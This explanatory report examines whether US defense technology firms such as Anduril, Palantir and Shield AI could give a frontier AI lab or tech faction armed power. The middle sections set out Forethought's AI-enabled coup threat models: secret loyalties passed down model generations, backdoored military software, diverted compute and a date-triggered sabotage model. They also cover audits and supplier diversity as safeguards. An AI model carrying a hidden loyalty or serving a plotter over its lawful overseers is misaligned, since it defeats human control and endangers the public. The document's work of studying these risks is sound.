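# Defense technology firms as a link between private AI and armed force in the United States

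## The companies, their products and their customers

Defense technology firms, usually backed by venture capital, sell software-centered weapons, targeting systems and surveillance systems to armed forces and police. The best known in the United States are Anduril Industries, Palantir Technologies and Shield AI. Anduril builds drones, missiles and the software that links them. Palantir sells software that combines data from separate sources and helps users pick targets, and Shield AI makes software that flies aircraft without a human pilot. The US government is a major customer of all three.

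The growth of defense technology firms has coincided with that of the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier lab has computing power, money and the models themselves, but it has no soldiers or police and so lacks coercive force, the ability to make people comply by violence, arrest or the credible threat of either. Could a lab get such force through the firms that make weapons and targeting software? The same question applies to a tech faction, a group of technology founders, investors and executives who act together for political ends inside or outside government.

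Making a weapon, possessing it, operating it and having the authority to order its use are separate things, though people often confuse them when arguing about these firms. Lockheed Martin has made fighter aircraft for decades but has no air force. A manufacturer has physical custody of a weapon in the factory or on a test range, until the customer takes delivery. Operating the weapon takes trained people, fuel, munitions, communications, maintenance and now a good deal of software. Company staff sometimes do part of that work for the military under contract, and a company that keeps updating a system after the sale retains some influence over how it runs. The authority to order a weapon's use rests on law and on other people's acceptance, and owning shares in a weapons company does not confer it. In the US armed forces, that authority runs from the president through the secretary of defense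 to commanders in the field.

Either an army or a company can lack something it needs to use weapons. An army may have full authority over a system but be unable to keep it running for long without the vendor's engineers. A company may have a warehouse of drones but nobody willing to launch them. People planning to seize power illegally would act without lawful authority, but they would still need custody of enough weapons and either people or machines to operate them.

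### Anduril

Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, started Anduril in 2017 with other technology entrepreneurs. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, describes one of the company's earliest government jobs, a "virtual wall" on the Mexican border that it began building with the Department of Homeland Security in 2018. The wall is a chain of surveillance towers with commercial cameras and sensors. Computer vision software picks out people and objects of interest, and a platform called Lattice merges the feeds and alerts Border Patrol agents to suspicious activity. Anduril makes the towers and the software, but only the agents can arrest anyone. More than 300 towers now stand along the southern border, at a cost of about $861 million.

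Lattice has remained the center of Anduril's business. The company's drones use it to communicate with each other and with their human operators, to identify and track targets, and to maneuver defensively. The Space Force uses it to combine surveillance data from space. The Army has also given Anduril a project to equip soldiers with augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft had won that project in 2018 under a contract worth up to $22 billion but, as Toh and Ayoub note, produced no effective prototype.

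Besides software, Anduril's products include Fury, a semi-autonomous fighter aircraft, the Barracuda family of autonomous air vehicles, and the underwater vehicles Dive-LD and Dive-XL (林, 2026, *AI 軍事新創安杜里爾估值翻倍達 610 億 業界關注何時上市*). An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon is funding work toward such weapons. Toh and Ayoub report heavy investment in drones that can keep striking targets after losing contact with their operators.

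Anduril also has customers outside the United States. Britain's defence ministry selected it as one of four firms for a drone "wingman" project (Shone, *Anduril*, 2026).

Investors value Anduril at about $90 billion, up from $61 billion in May, according to Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*. The new valuation was set in October 2026 by an offer that let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of shares. It is about 41 times the company's 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion. In July, Jeans and Wang (2026), in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, had reported talks at a still higher figure. A digest of foreign press coverage, 商傳媒's *美軍事科技新創安杜里爾估值飆升 潛力 IPO 引市場矚目* (2026), gives expected 2026 revenue of $4.3 billion and an operating loss of about $1.2 billion, numbers best treated as rough. Anduril is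 not publicly traded, and chief executive Brian Schimpf said in July that it was in no rush to list its shares, though Luckey has said he wants to take the company public eventually.

### Palantir

Palantir is older and makes no weapons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, wondered whether the software PayPal used to detect fraud could identify terrorists. He recruited a law school classmate, Alex Karp, and several Silicon Valley colleagues, and they launched the company in 2003. Karp is now chief executive and Thiel chairs the board. In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence agencies, invested about $2 million early on, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. By 2008 Palantir was doing business with the national security branches of the government.

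Palantir's flagship product, Foundry, makes the large, incompatible data sets that a customer has collected or bought usable together. Gotham, which Palantir built for military and intelligence customers, works on data that Foundry has organized. It uses AI to help officers identify targets and decide which forces and weapons to send, and in what order. The Maven Smart System gives commanders one point of access to the military's many data sources, with AI tools for analyzing them. The Army has used it in combat operations to view the battlefield and choose potential targets. Software of this kind combines sensor and intelligence data to find, rank and assign targets, which makes it targeting software whether or not a human approves each step.

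All branches of the armed forces have bought from Palantir. In 2025 the Army combined its 75 Palantir contracts into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon has since made the company's battlefield platform, the Maven Smart System, a program of record, which gives it its own continuing line in the defense budget, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. Planned spending on the system is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the original 2024 budget.

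Palantir also works for agencies that use force inside the country. Toh and Ayoub describe a case management system that it built for the Department of Homeland Security. The system compiles immigration records, employment data, location information and hundreds of other data points into reports on people whom the department might detain or deport. Palantir has also sold predictive policing software to local police departments. These contracts matter at least as much as the military ones for understanding coercive force at home, since the state controls people there far more often through arrest than through military weapons.

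Palantir went public in 2020, so its accounts are much easier to see than those of the other two companies. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue rose 96% from a year earlier to $2.3 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*), and its market value was about $430 billion. It expects revenue of about $8.53 billion for the full year. Net income for the quarter was $1.13 billion, and Palantir had $10.4 billion in cash and US Treasury securities at the end of September (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*).

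American businesses paid Palantir $984 million in the quarter, more than the $953 million it received from the US government. The company has become less dependent on Washington than its reputation suggests, but the government still supplied about two-fifths of its revenue, and a break between them would seriously damage Palantir.

### Shield AI

Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded Shield AI in 2015 with his brother Ryan Tseng and the engineer Andrew Reiter. The company's main product is Hivemind, software that pilots aircraft. In 2024 the Navy and the Coast Guard gave it contracts for drones that Hivemind flies.

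Shield AI's most ambitious aircraft is X-BAT, a fighter jet with no pilot aboard. In October 2026 the Navy added $150 million to an existing Other Transaction agreement for the jet. These agreements are exempt from most standard contracting rules. Congress first meant them for research and prototypes, but the Pentagon now uses them for production too. According to Cook (2026), in *Shield AI lands $150M Navy contract to advance AI-piloted fighter jet*, the company is matching the Navy's $150 million with its own money, and the new funds go partly to features that would make the jet exportable to NATO allies. Shield AI (2026) put the combined investment by company and government at $400 million. The company has secured a large factory site near Seattle to build the jet.

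On November 5, 2026, Shield AI announced that it was raising $2.5 billion at a valuation of $28.8 billion and buying the radar maker Echodyne in a deal worth $5.3 billion (Shield AI, *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion*, 2026). Shield AI remains private, and its valuation is more than double the March figure (Stanciuc, *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation*, 2026). The company began with software, and buying Echodyne, whose radars detect drones, takes it further into hardware.

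Toh and Ayoub report that Shield AI relies on Palantir for key components of its technology, so Palantir can gain when the smaller firm wins a contract.

### Size beside the traditional contractors

Most Pentagon money still goes to companies other than the newer defense technology firms. About a third of the department's annual contract commitments go to five of the primes, the large traditional contractors that hold the main Pentagon contracts: Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing. Toh and Ayoub calculated from procurement records that Lockheed Martin had $76 billion in defense revenue in fiscal year 2025 and RTX had $35 billion, compared with $912 million for Anduril and $903 million for Palantir. Anduril and Palantir together took in about 2.4% of Lockheed's total.

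Lockheed reported about $75 billion in revenue from all customers for 2025, slightly less than the Brennan Center's count of its defense revenue alone. The procurement records probably show what the government committed during the year, which differs from what a company earned. They also omit classified purchases and cover only the Defense Department, so Anduril's total revenue of $2.2 billion and its $912 million from the Pentagon can both be correct.

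Between fiscal years 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defense revenue grew by a median of 143% a year, the fastest among the 100 contractors with the highest defense revenues in 2025. Palantir came fifth, at 54%. Anduril's percentage is inflated because the company started from nothing, but its revenue also rose steeply in dollars, from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025. Palantir took 14 years to grow from $15 million to $903 million.

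Investors expect this to continue, and by February 2026 the stock market valued Palantir above four of the five biggest prime contractors. High valuations let these firms raise money, buy other companies and build factories ahead of orders, but the aircraft, warships and missiles that US forces have today came overwhelmingly from the primes. A group that gained complete control of Anduril, Palantir and Shield AI would control a small part of American weapons production and a much larger part of the software commanders use to view the battlefield.

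### The main awards of 2026

Several contracts in 2026 moved Anduril from prototypes toward large-scale production. In March, according to 林, the Army combined its purchases of Anduril's commercial technology into a ten-year agreement worth up to $20 billion. In June the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics, a long-established drone maker, to build its first drone wingmen, aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril's entry is the Fury, which the Air Force calls the FQ-44. Six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Buying the aircraft and software from different companies makes it harder for any one supplier to control the whole system.

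The Army's new command system, Next Generation Command and Control, is a network of hardware and software that lets commanders exchange data quickly and act on it. Anduril and Lockheed Martin developed rival versions for nearly a year, and in June the Army picked Anduril to lead the common data layer, the shared foundation on which other companies' sensors and applications run. In October, Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, reported the follow-on contract, which extends the system to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific.

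Lattice is the network's common layer. In announcing the award, Anduril said that "No single company should control every element of the Army's command-and-control stack." It says the common layer lets the Army add other firms' products without rebuilding the system each time, but the layer's supplier is also the hardest to replace because every other product has to connect to it. The technology is still being developed. After a July test in the Mojave Desert, Army leaders called the system a success but conceded that the hardware had performed poorly in the heat; soldiers had cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

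In July, the Pentagon signed a framework agreement with Anduril to expand production of the Barracuda-500, according to *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW* (Singsit, 2026). The Barracuda-500 is a low-cost stand-off weapon, which a crew can launch from a distance.

In October the White House and Anduril announced a shipyard in Baltimore County, Maryland, that will make components for Virginia-class attack submarines. The Navy's contract is worth up to $2.9 billion, and Anduril plans to add $3.7 billion of its own (Harper 2026, *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*). Operations should begin in 2030. Anduril will deliver the parts to two established yards, Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding, for final assembly, so it will not possess a and complete submarine itself. President Trump said that the government would have a stake of about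 40% in the Maryland yard (Williams 2026, *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*).

Nearly all the dollar figures here are ceilings. The base period of the $1.8 billion command contract, for example, is worth $162.8 million, about 9% of the ceiling. The Army can stop well before spending the full amount, so it is freer to end the contract than the announcements suggest.

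### How Silicon Valley returned to defense work

Defense contracts for silicon semiconductors helped build Silicon Valley in the 1950s and 1960s, and Pentagon research money paid for the foundations of the internet. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dates the technology industry's estrangement from the military to the 1990s. At a Pentagon dinner in 1993, deputy defense secretary William Perry warned contractors to expect deep and lasting cuts, and dozens of firms merged over the next two decades into today's five big prime contractors. Technology companies meanwhile found a larger market in consumers. The Iraq war and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance made the Valley warier of government. Palantir was an exception, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, openly scorned founders who preferred photo-sharing apps to national defense.

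The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with Google, Palantir and other companies to develop software that could search drone footage and satellite images for people and objects of interest. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter demanding that their company leave the project, and some resigned. Google let its contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Maven went on without Google and grew into the system that Palantir now supplies. The protest showed that a technology company's staff could force it out of military work, at least when they were hard to replace and the contract was small.

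Google soon returned to defense work. In 2022 it and three other companies shared a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and in early 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons. That July the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to develop prototype AI agents for military use, and at the end of the year it launched a platform for its own workforce on Google's Gemini model. Toh and Ayoub report that by March 2026 the Pentagon had also certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems. US forces used Claude in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, and in February to analyze intelligence and identify targets for strikes on Iran. By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were openly disputing what limits the company could set on military use of Claude.

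Some AI companies supply the military through other contractors. Anthropic supplied its model through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. In a $100 million Pentagon contest for software to direct drone swarms, a team led by the autonomous-vehicle company Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into machine-readable instructions. OpenAI would not make, possess or command the drones under that plan.

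## The view that these firms could give a private group armed power

The case for this view starts from rulers' dependence on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. The report comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superhuman AI.

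An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group that uses AI to do what once required many people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier labs. Only the lab leaders would start without an armed force, and defense technology firms are an obvious place to look for one.

### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

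The simplest danger is a workforce that obeys only its leader. In one scenario from Forethought, a military buys robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival country is rising. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused. Robots like these mostly help people who already hold office, but a chief executive could also use obedient AI for technical work that employees would question or report.

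A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system by its makers, to serve a person or group other than its official user. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which such a loyalty could spread from an AI lab to the military. A chief executive replaces the lab's researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the models it helps build. Some of those models eventually write software for military robots and drones, perhaps years after the executive's order. The military then fields weapons that have passed its safety tests but will obey the executive when called on.

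Anthropic researchers have trained a model to sabotage the code it writes, but only after a certain date. In 2025, Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, that this was a loose analogy for a secret loyalty, and that thorough testing would probably expose any such loyalty in the models of the time. Models have become much more capable since. Davidson expects advanced systems to hide a loyalty at least as well as a human spy, who can fool colleagues for years and act only on rare occasions.

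A small group could also have much better AI than anyone else. Forethought expects the number of leading labs to shrink as training costs rise, and the first lab to automate its own research could gain a large lead over the others. That lab's executives might keep the most dangerous abilities, such as weapons design and hacking, to themselves on security grounds. Davidson estimates that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of the lab's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people working out how to seize power.

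Davidson describes three ways of taking power. In a military coup, plotters take over the existing armed forces, either by winning over soldiers or by exploiting a hidden flaw in military software. With "self-built hard power," a group makes its own weapons and builds up the industry to produce them. In autocratization, someone wins office and then removes the limits on its power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela.

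Davidson expects autocratization in the United States to be slow, because changing the Constitution takes large majorities in Congress and among the states. It could still lead to a military coup if an elected leader pushed through careless automation of the armed forces. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a political movement allied with the leading AI company would have the best chance of success. Davidson agreed, because the politicians would bring legitimacy and the company money and superhuman AI. A tech faction with members in both government and AI companies would look much like this alliance.

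### Where defense firms enter the argument

Forethought names no defense firm in the report's main text and discusses contractors only in general terms. Applied to companies like Anduril, Palantir and Shield AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI will be able to do the work, including the fighting, for which rulers now need many willing people. Davidson and colleagues state this directly.
2. A frontier lab has the AI but lacks weapons factories, security clearances and military customers. This extends their argument.
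3. Defense technology firms have these things. This is also an extension.
4. Weapons depend more and more on software that a few people write. Davidson and colleagues say something close to this: AI from a single lab might one day design most military systems.
5. As weapons become more autonomous, fewer people remain who could refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues state this directly.
6. A lab or tech faction that controlled a defense technology firm, or the AI that writes its software, could therefore gain coercive force. The part about the AI comes from Davidson and colleagues, while the part about controlling the firm is an extension.

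In the interview, Wiblin said that a company building the industrial base for a coup would probably be a military contractor, because that would give it a legitimate reason to have the factories. It could then stop delivering weapons and keep them. Davidson replied that government oversight of what the company could produce would be a real protection but was not guaranteed, especially if the company found reasons to avoid it.

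### How well the premises hold up

A small force can carry out a coup if the rest of the army stands aside. According to figures Forethought cites, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson draws on the work of Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters succeed by convincing everyone that they will win. Davidson guessed that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough to take over a country today if AI also helped the plotters with political strategy.

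That guess deserves little weight. Successful coups have mostly happened in countries without a settled democracy. In mature democracies, soldiers tend to stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same. The plotters would also have to govern afterwards. Davidson thinks that if AI had replaced only the soldiers, Americans would refuse to accept the new government and the country would stop functioning. To stay in power, the new rulers would need AI and robots to do much of the civilian work too, which is a much harder condition to meet than having good autonomous weapons.

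The argument's premise that AI labs are cut off from the military is overstated, since several already work for the Pentagon. They still lack weapons factories, but a lab with sufficiently advanced AI might not need a defense firm to supply them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces all its employees with AI, raises trillions of dollars and builds its own factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones. If that is possible, a defense firm would be most useful to plotters earlier, when AI could operate weapons without many soldiers but could not yet build an industry by itself.

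The premise about factories does not hold for Palantir, which sells only software. Firms that do have factories also have employees, suppliers and a customer waiting for deliveries. Davidson and colleagues themselves write that building a significant force today is slow, and that others would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national military. A weapons contract would give a company an excuse for having drones in a warehouse, but not for failing to deliver them to the Army. The company's staff would also have to go along with keeping them.

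The premise about software is more troubling. In episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, from August 2025, host Daniel Filan asked whether arms makers had ever used their own fighter planes to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no case and gave two reasons. The planes need soldiers, who are trained by the military and strongly committed to the law. The military also buys from several companies, which would all have to conspire. Davidson thinks AI could remove both obstacles, because autonomous weapons would not need the soldiers and one dominant lab's AI might design every supplier's weapons.

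An AI lab could gain armed power without owning a weapons company, and buying one would draw attention. Forethought notes that contractors might all have to use the leading lab's AI to stay competitive, and that this AI could put secret loyalties or hidden flaws into whatever it helped them build. The traditional prime contractors would be as exposed as Anduril.

Davidson also told AXRP why the plan might fail. A real military would have hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and a lab's model would have to make all of them, or enough of them, controllable by the same few people. Contractors might have human engineers or other AI systems review the designs and catch the flaws. The military has its own security checks and already worries about Chinese spies inside the labs. In this account, contractors are one of the obstacles to a coup by a lab. This is a better reason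 to worry about who controls them than their ownership of factories, because if the same people controlled both the lab and the contractor, the contractor's engineers could no longer independently check the lab's work.

Soldiers can disobey orders, and replacing them with weapons that simply follow instructions would remove that possibility. But these weapons would obey whoever the military put in command, so a company would not control them unless they also contained a secret loyalty to it, a backdoor or some other means of access. Davidson thinks a well-designed AI force could be harder to use in a coup than a human one, because engineers could make it refuse under a wider range of conditions than human psychology allows. Militaries may not want such a force, since commanders could object that a weapon that stops to consider the law during a battle is slow and unreliable.

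### Building a private force or taking over the military's own

A company could gain armed power by building weapons outside the military or by gaining hidden influence over weapons the military already uses. Building a private force requires factories, materials and secrecy, but does not depend on the government adopting autonomous weapons first. Hidden influence requires almost no industry, but it works only if the military has fielded enough autonomous weapons for a few people to seize power with them.

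Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. In three of them, someone takes control of weapons that the military has already fielded, through a command structure that makes them obey one person, through secret loyalties, or through hacking. The fourth is a rapid, secret build-up of new weapons. Davidson and colleagues say they are most concerned about a military that has widely deployed fully autonomous systems, which suggests that influence from within is the greater danger. They consider it less plausible that a chief executive would set out to build a secret army. They think an AI company would more likely become a dominant industrial power first, with the public's approval, and turn its factories to weapons only when challenged.

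All of this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. The April 2025 paper described such AI as well beyond the systems of the day but plausible within five or ten years. A private force would also need AI that could do physical work, because a secret factory cannot have many human workers. Davidson told AXRP that a president's plan to build weapons in automated factories and keep them out of the regular military would depend heavily on what superintelligent AI could do with a small amount of physical infrastructure. A company's plan would depend on the same assumption.

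Davidson sees secrecy as a further difficulty for companies. A lab has to hide what it is doing for years, while a president can openly demand obedient weapons and claim a legal right to them as commander in chief. Someone might keep a copy of an old model, test it with methods that did not exist when the lab trained it, and discover its secret loyalty. But a lab already has the most powerful AI, which a president would first have to obtain. Davidson does not settle which kind of coup is more likely.

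When asked, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the figure "very made up." Davidson reasoned that a coup might have to get past two uncertain steps, each with a probability of about 40%, for a combined 16%, then wondered whether the total should be higher because a coup could come from either a lab or the executive branch. The estimate includes every kind of AI-enabled coup, so the chance of one carried out through a defense firm must be smaller.

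### The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose

The main protection against secret loyalties is an audit that looks for them. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code behind it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Forethought cites, teams tried to find an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. An army that buys finished software from a contractor could easily be in the same position as the team that failed, unless its contract gives it access to the models that helped write the software.

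Labs could also make tampering harder by dividing a model's development among separate teams, having several people review all the code, and recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that anyone could later check whether it had changed. Davidson has suggested that labs deposit copies of their models in a secure facility, where future auditors could examine them with better tools. An executive planning to give a model a secret loyalty then couldn't count on being able to destroy the evidence.

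A second safeguard is to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. If two labs trained their models separately, each model could audit the other. Davidson also imagines robots that one lab's AI controls and another lab's AI can shut down. But Forethought warns that if several contractors all rely on AI from the same lab, the military still has a single point of failure. Splitting the drone wingmen and their software among several companies would protect the Air Force only if those companies did not all build their products with the same model. To check this, the Pentagon would have to ask its contractors which models they use.

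Davidson and colleagues also want rules on who may direct military AI. They say no single person should control enough of it to stage a coup, and orders should pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a veto for judges. Once AI becomes very good at designing weapons, they would bar private companies, and small groups of officials without outside oversight, from using it to develop weapons on their own. They cite the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, as an example of military buying with less oversight than usual. They worry that a head of state or senior officer could abuse such a channel to build a personal guard.

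The authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argue that some are hard for one side to remove alone, such as terms of service, which a government cannot simply rewrite. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested that claim. The authors also argue that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, so even a safeguard that a determined plotter could defeat might prevent most attempts.

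### Objections and replies

A private coup of this kind has few precedents. Davidson's closest example is an American fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country where it did business, but it had to work through that country's army. Filan mentioned Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader who marched on Moscow and then gave up, but Prigozhin already had a trained private force. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no private group that had developed a new technology and used it to take over a country, but he defended the scenario by arguing that new technologies have often shifted power. That is a reason to take the scenario seriously, but it gives little indication of how likely it is.

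Wiblin objected that people would see the danger coming, and that Congress has a large say in what the military buys and no interest in helping a president or a company seize power. Davidson agreed that many people would raise the alarm and that the government would take precautions. But he said the signs might be ambiguous, and officials who feared falling behind China could dismiss secret loyalties as hypothetical. By the time anyone looked, the loyalties might have been in place for years. This reply is hard to test, because a perfectly hidden loyalty would look the same as no loyalty at all.

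Filan said that a lab that had taught its AI to deceive everyone else would have to wonder whether the AI was also deceiving the lab. If it were, the coup would put the AI in power instead of the executives. Davidson answered that the lab could check the AI's real aims with tests it kept secret from the AI. Davidson also expected that a lab could give an AI a secret loyalty before AIs were able to hide their own aims without help. Filan pointed out that a plotter would probably want to push its AI into the military faster than its rivals, which would make any hidden fault more dangerous. Davidson conceded that a lab worried about losing control of its AI might hold back, but expected that many labs would not be worried enough.

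The proposal to make military AI obey the law has drawbacks. The law is often unclear, and Filan noted that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. A military that followed the letter of today's law in every crisis might prevent changes that later generations would welcome. Davidson accepted the point and added that no choice is neutral, because a government that automates its forces also decides, knowingly or not, which side they will take in a constitutional crisis.

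The warning could also backfire, because a leader who believed that AI companies might stage a coup could use that fear to put allies in charge of the companies, which would concentrate power further. Davidson worries that talk of coups will turn into accusations against particular people, and often prefers the term "system integrity," meaning that a system does what its makers say it does and that nobody has tampered with it.

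## The view that the government keeps control of force

The main argument against a private route to armed power is that an arms maker depends on the state for nearly everything it does. The US government is almost the only lawful buyer of American missiles and combat aircraft. Its forces take possession of the finished weapons, and its officers decide when to fire them. If a company misbehaves, the government can stop paying it, withdraw the security clearances its staff need, or buy from a rival.

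### One main buyer

Unlike an office software company, a cruise missile maker that loses the Pentagon as a customer has few alternatives, because it cannot sell its missiles to private buyers and needs Washington's approval to sell them to foreign governments. Even export orders can run through the Pentagon. In October 2026 the Pentagon agreed with BAE Systems on a plan to buy up to 25,000 guidance sections a year for a rocket that shoots down drones. According to *Pentagon Signs Deal With BAE Systems* (2026), output could rise to 35,000 a year to supply allies, once they submit requests through the US government's Foreign Military Sales program. Congress still has to authorize and fund the American purchases.

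Anduril's agreement for the Barracuda-500 has similar conditions. The Air Force wants cruise missiles for about $218,000 each, compared with more than $1.3 million for the standoff missile it buys now, and in July it reached agreements with three competing firms. The agreements set terms but do not order any missiles (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles it can buy*). The missiles must first complete their tests, and Congress must approve purchases over several years. The firms have a reason to expand their production lines now, but the government can still decide to buy very little.

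Anduril is putting more money than the Navy into the shipyard in Maryland, according to *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production* (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026). This makes the company even more dependent on the government, because if the Navy changed its plans, Anduril would own a very expensive shipyard with few other possible customers.

The government can also become dependent on its suppliers. The prime contractors have spread their factories across many congressional districts, which makes their programs hard to cancel, and Toh and Ayoub think Anduril may be copying them. Anduril has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and has announced plans for others in Ohio and Rhode Island. For now, the sums are small by Pentagon standards. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted $5.8 billion set aside for nine notable AI firms in the last fiscal year, about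 0.6% of a budget of nearly $1 trillion.

The single-buyer argument fits Anduril and Shield AI better than Palantir, which now earns more from American businesses than from the US government. It fits frontier labs worst, since most of their customers are businesses and consumers. Automation could weaken the argument further. A company whose factories ran without workers would have no factory wages to pay and could keep operating longer after the government stopped paying, though it would still have to pay for electricity, materials and parts.

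### Custody, command and rival suppliers

When the Air Force accepts an aircraft, it moves the aircraft to a base where its own people guard, fuel and arm it. A company engineer may work on the aircraft every day but has no authority to send it anywhere. Military law requires troops to obey their officers' lawful orders, and it gives a contractor's chief executive no power to command them.

The government also decides who may see classified information. A firm whose staff lost their clearances could not work on the most advanced weapons or enter many of the places where the military keeps them. The Pentagon can also exclude a whole company, as it set out to do with Anthropic in 2026.

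These threats work best if another firm can take over. The Army replaced a supplier much larger than Anduril in 2025, when it moved its augmented-reality headset project from Microsoft to Anduril. But the change came seven years after the original award. The project had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023, when a member of Congress disclosed that most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment.

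The Air Force has tried to make switching suppliers easier by buying its drone wingmen separately from the software that flies them. The six companies in the software pool are Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace, Shield AI and the two aircraft makers, Anduril and General Atomics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. Anduril could therefore supply both the airframe and the software for some aircraft, but the Air Force would have other software to turn to.

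Mixing suppliers can create compatibility problems. In an exercise off California, the Navy struggled to control drone boats built by BlackSea Technologies and steered by Anduril's Lattice software. The Navy halted operations for safety reasons, and Anduril said it later fixed the mismatch between the two companies' systems. Toh and Ayoub also doubt that many real rivals will emerge. They warn that military AI could replace the old concentration among the prime contractors with a new one among technology firms.

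Military custody protects against a company taking control of weapons mainly because soldiers guard, arm and maintain them. If machines did that work and the company could change the machines' software remotely, possessing the weapons would give the military less control than it does today.

### How soon Anduril could match Lockheed Martin

Anduril's defense revenue of $912 million in fiscal 2025 was 1.2% of Lockheed Martin's $76 billion. To match that figure, it would have to grow about 83-fold. Its median growth of 143% a year means multiplying revenue by 2.43 annually, and the time needed follows from logarithms:

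years = ln(76,000 ÷ 912) ÷ ln(2.43) = 4.42 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 5

The median overstates Anduril's growth over the whole period. Between 2019 and 2025, its defense revenue grew at a compound rate of about 80% a year. At that rate, it would take seven and a half years to reach $76 billion.

| Fiscal year | Anduril's defense revenue at 143% growth | At 80% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
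| 2026 | $2.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2027 | $5.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2028 | $13.1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 2029 | $31.8 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 2030 | $77.3 billion | $17.2 billion |

Neither column is a forecast. The median comes from a handful of annual changes, most of them from a very low base. At 143% growth, the Pentagon would have to give Anduril an extra $45 billion in 2030 alone, more than RTX's entire defense revenue in 2025. By 2033 Anduril's revenue would exceed $1.1 trillion, more than the whole defense budget for 2026. Growth has to slow long before then, but nobody can predict when from past growth rates.

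Revenue is also a poor measure of armed power, as Lockheed shows. If Anduril matched Lockheed's revenue by 2030, the government would depend on Anduril much more, but the company would still need someone to operate its weapons.

### Company output beside US forces

The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, roughly 750,000 in the National Guard and reserves, and more than 700,000 state and local police officers. The output of the defense technology firms looks small by comparison.

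Anduril says its production line can deliver up to 150 drone wingmen a year. Even if the company kept a full year's output, it would have at most 150 aircraft, compared with the roughly 5,000 the Air Force flies, and it would still need runways, fuel and munitions. The Air Force plans to have just over 150 wingmen from both makers by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

Anduril says the Air Force intends to buy up to 8,000 low-cost cruise missiles a year from all the competing firms, with Anduril's deliveries starting in 2027. That is not far below the 10,000 drones that Davidson guessed might be enough to take over a country. But the versions the Air Force is buying must be launched from fighters, bombers or cargo planes, so a company that stockpiled them would also need military aircraft. And although a cruise missile can destroy a ministry from hundreds of miles away, it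 cannot occupy the building or arrest its staff.

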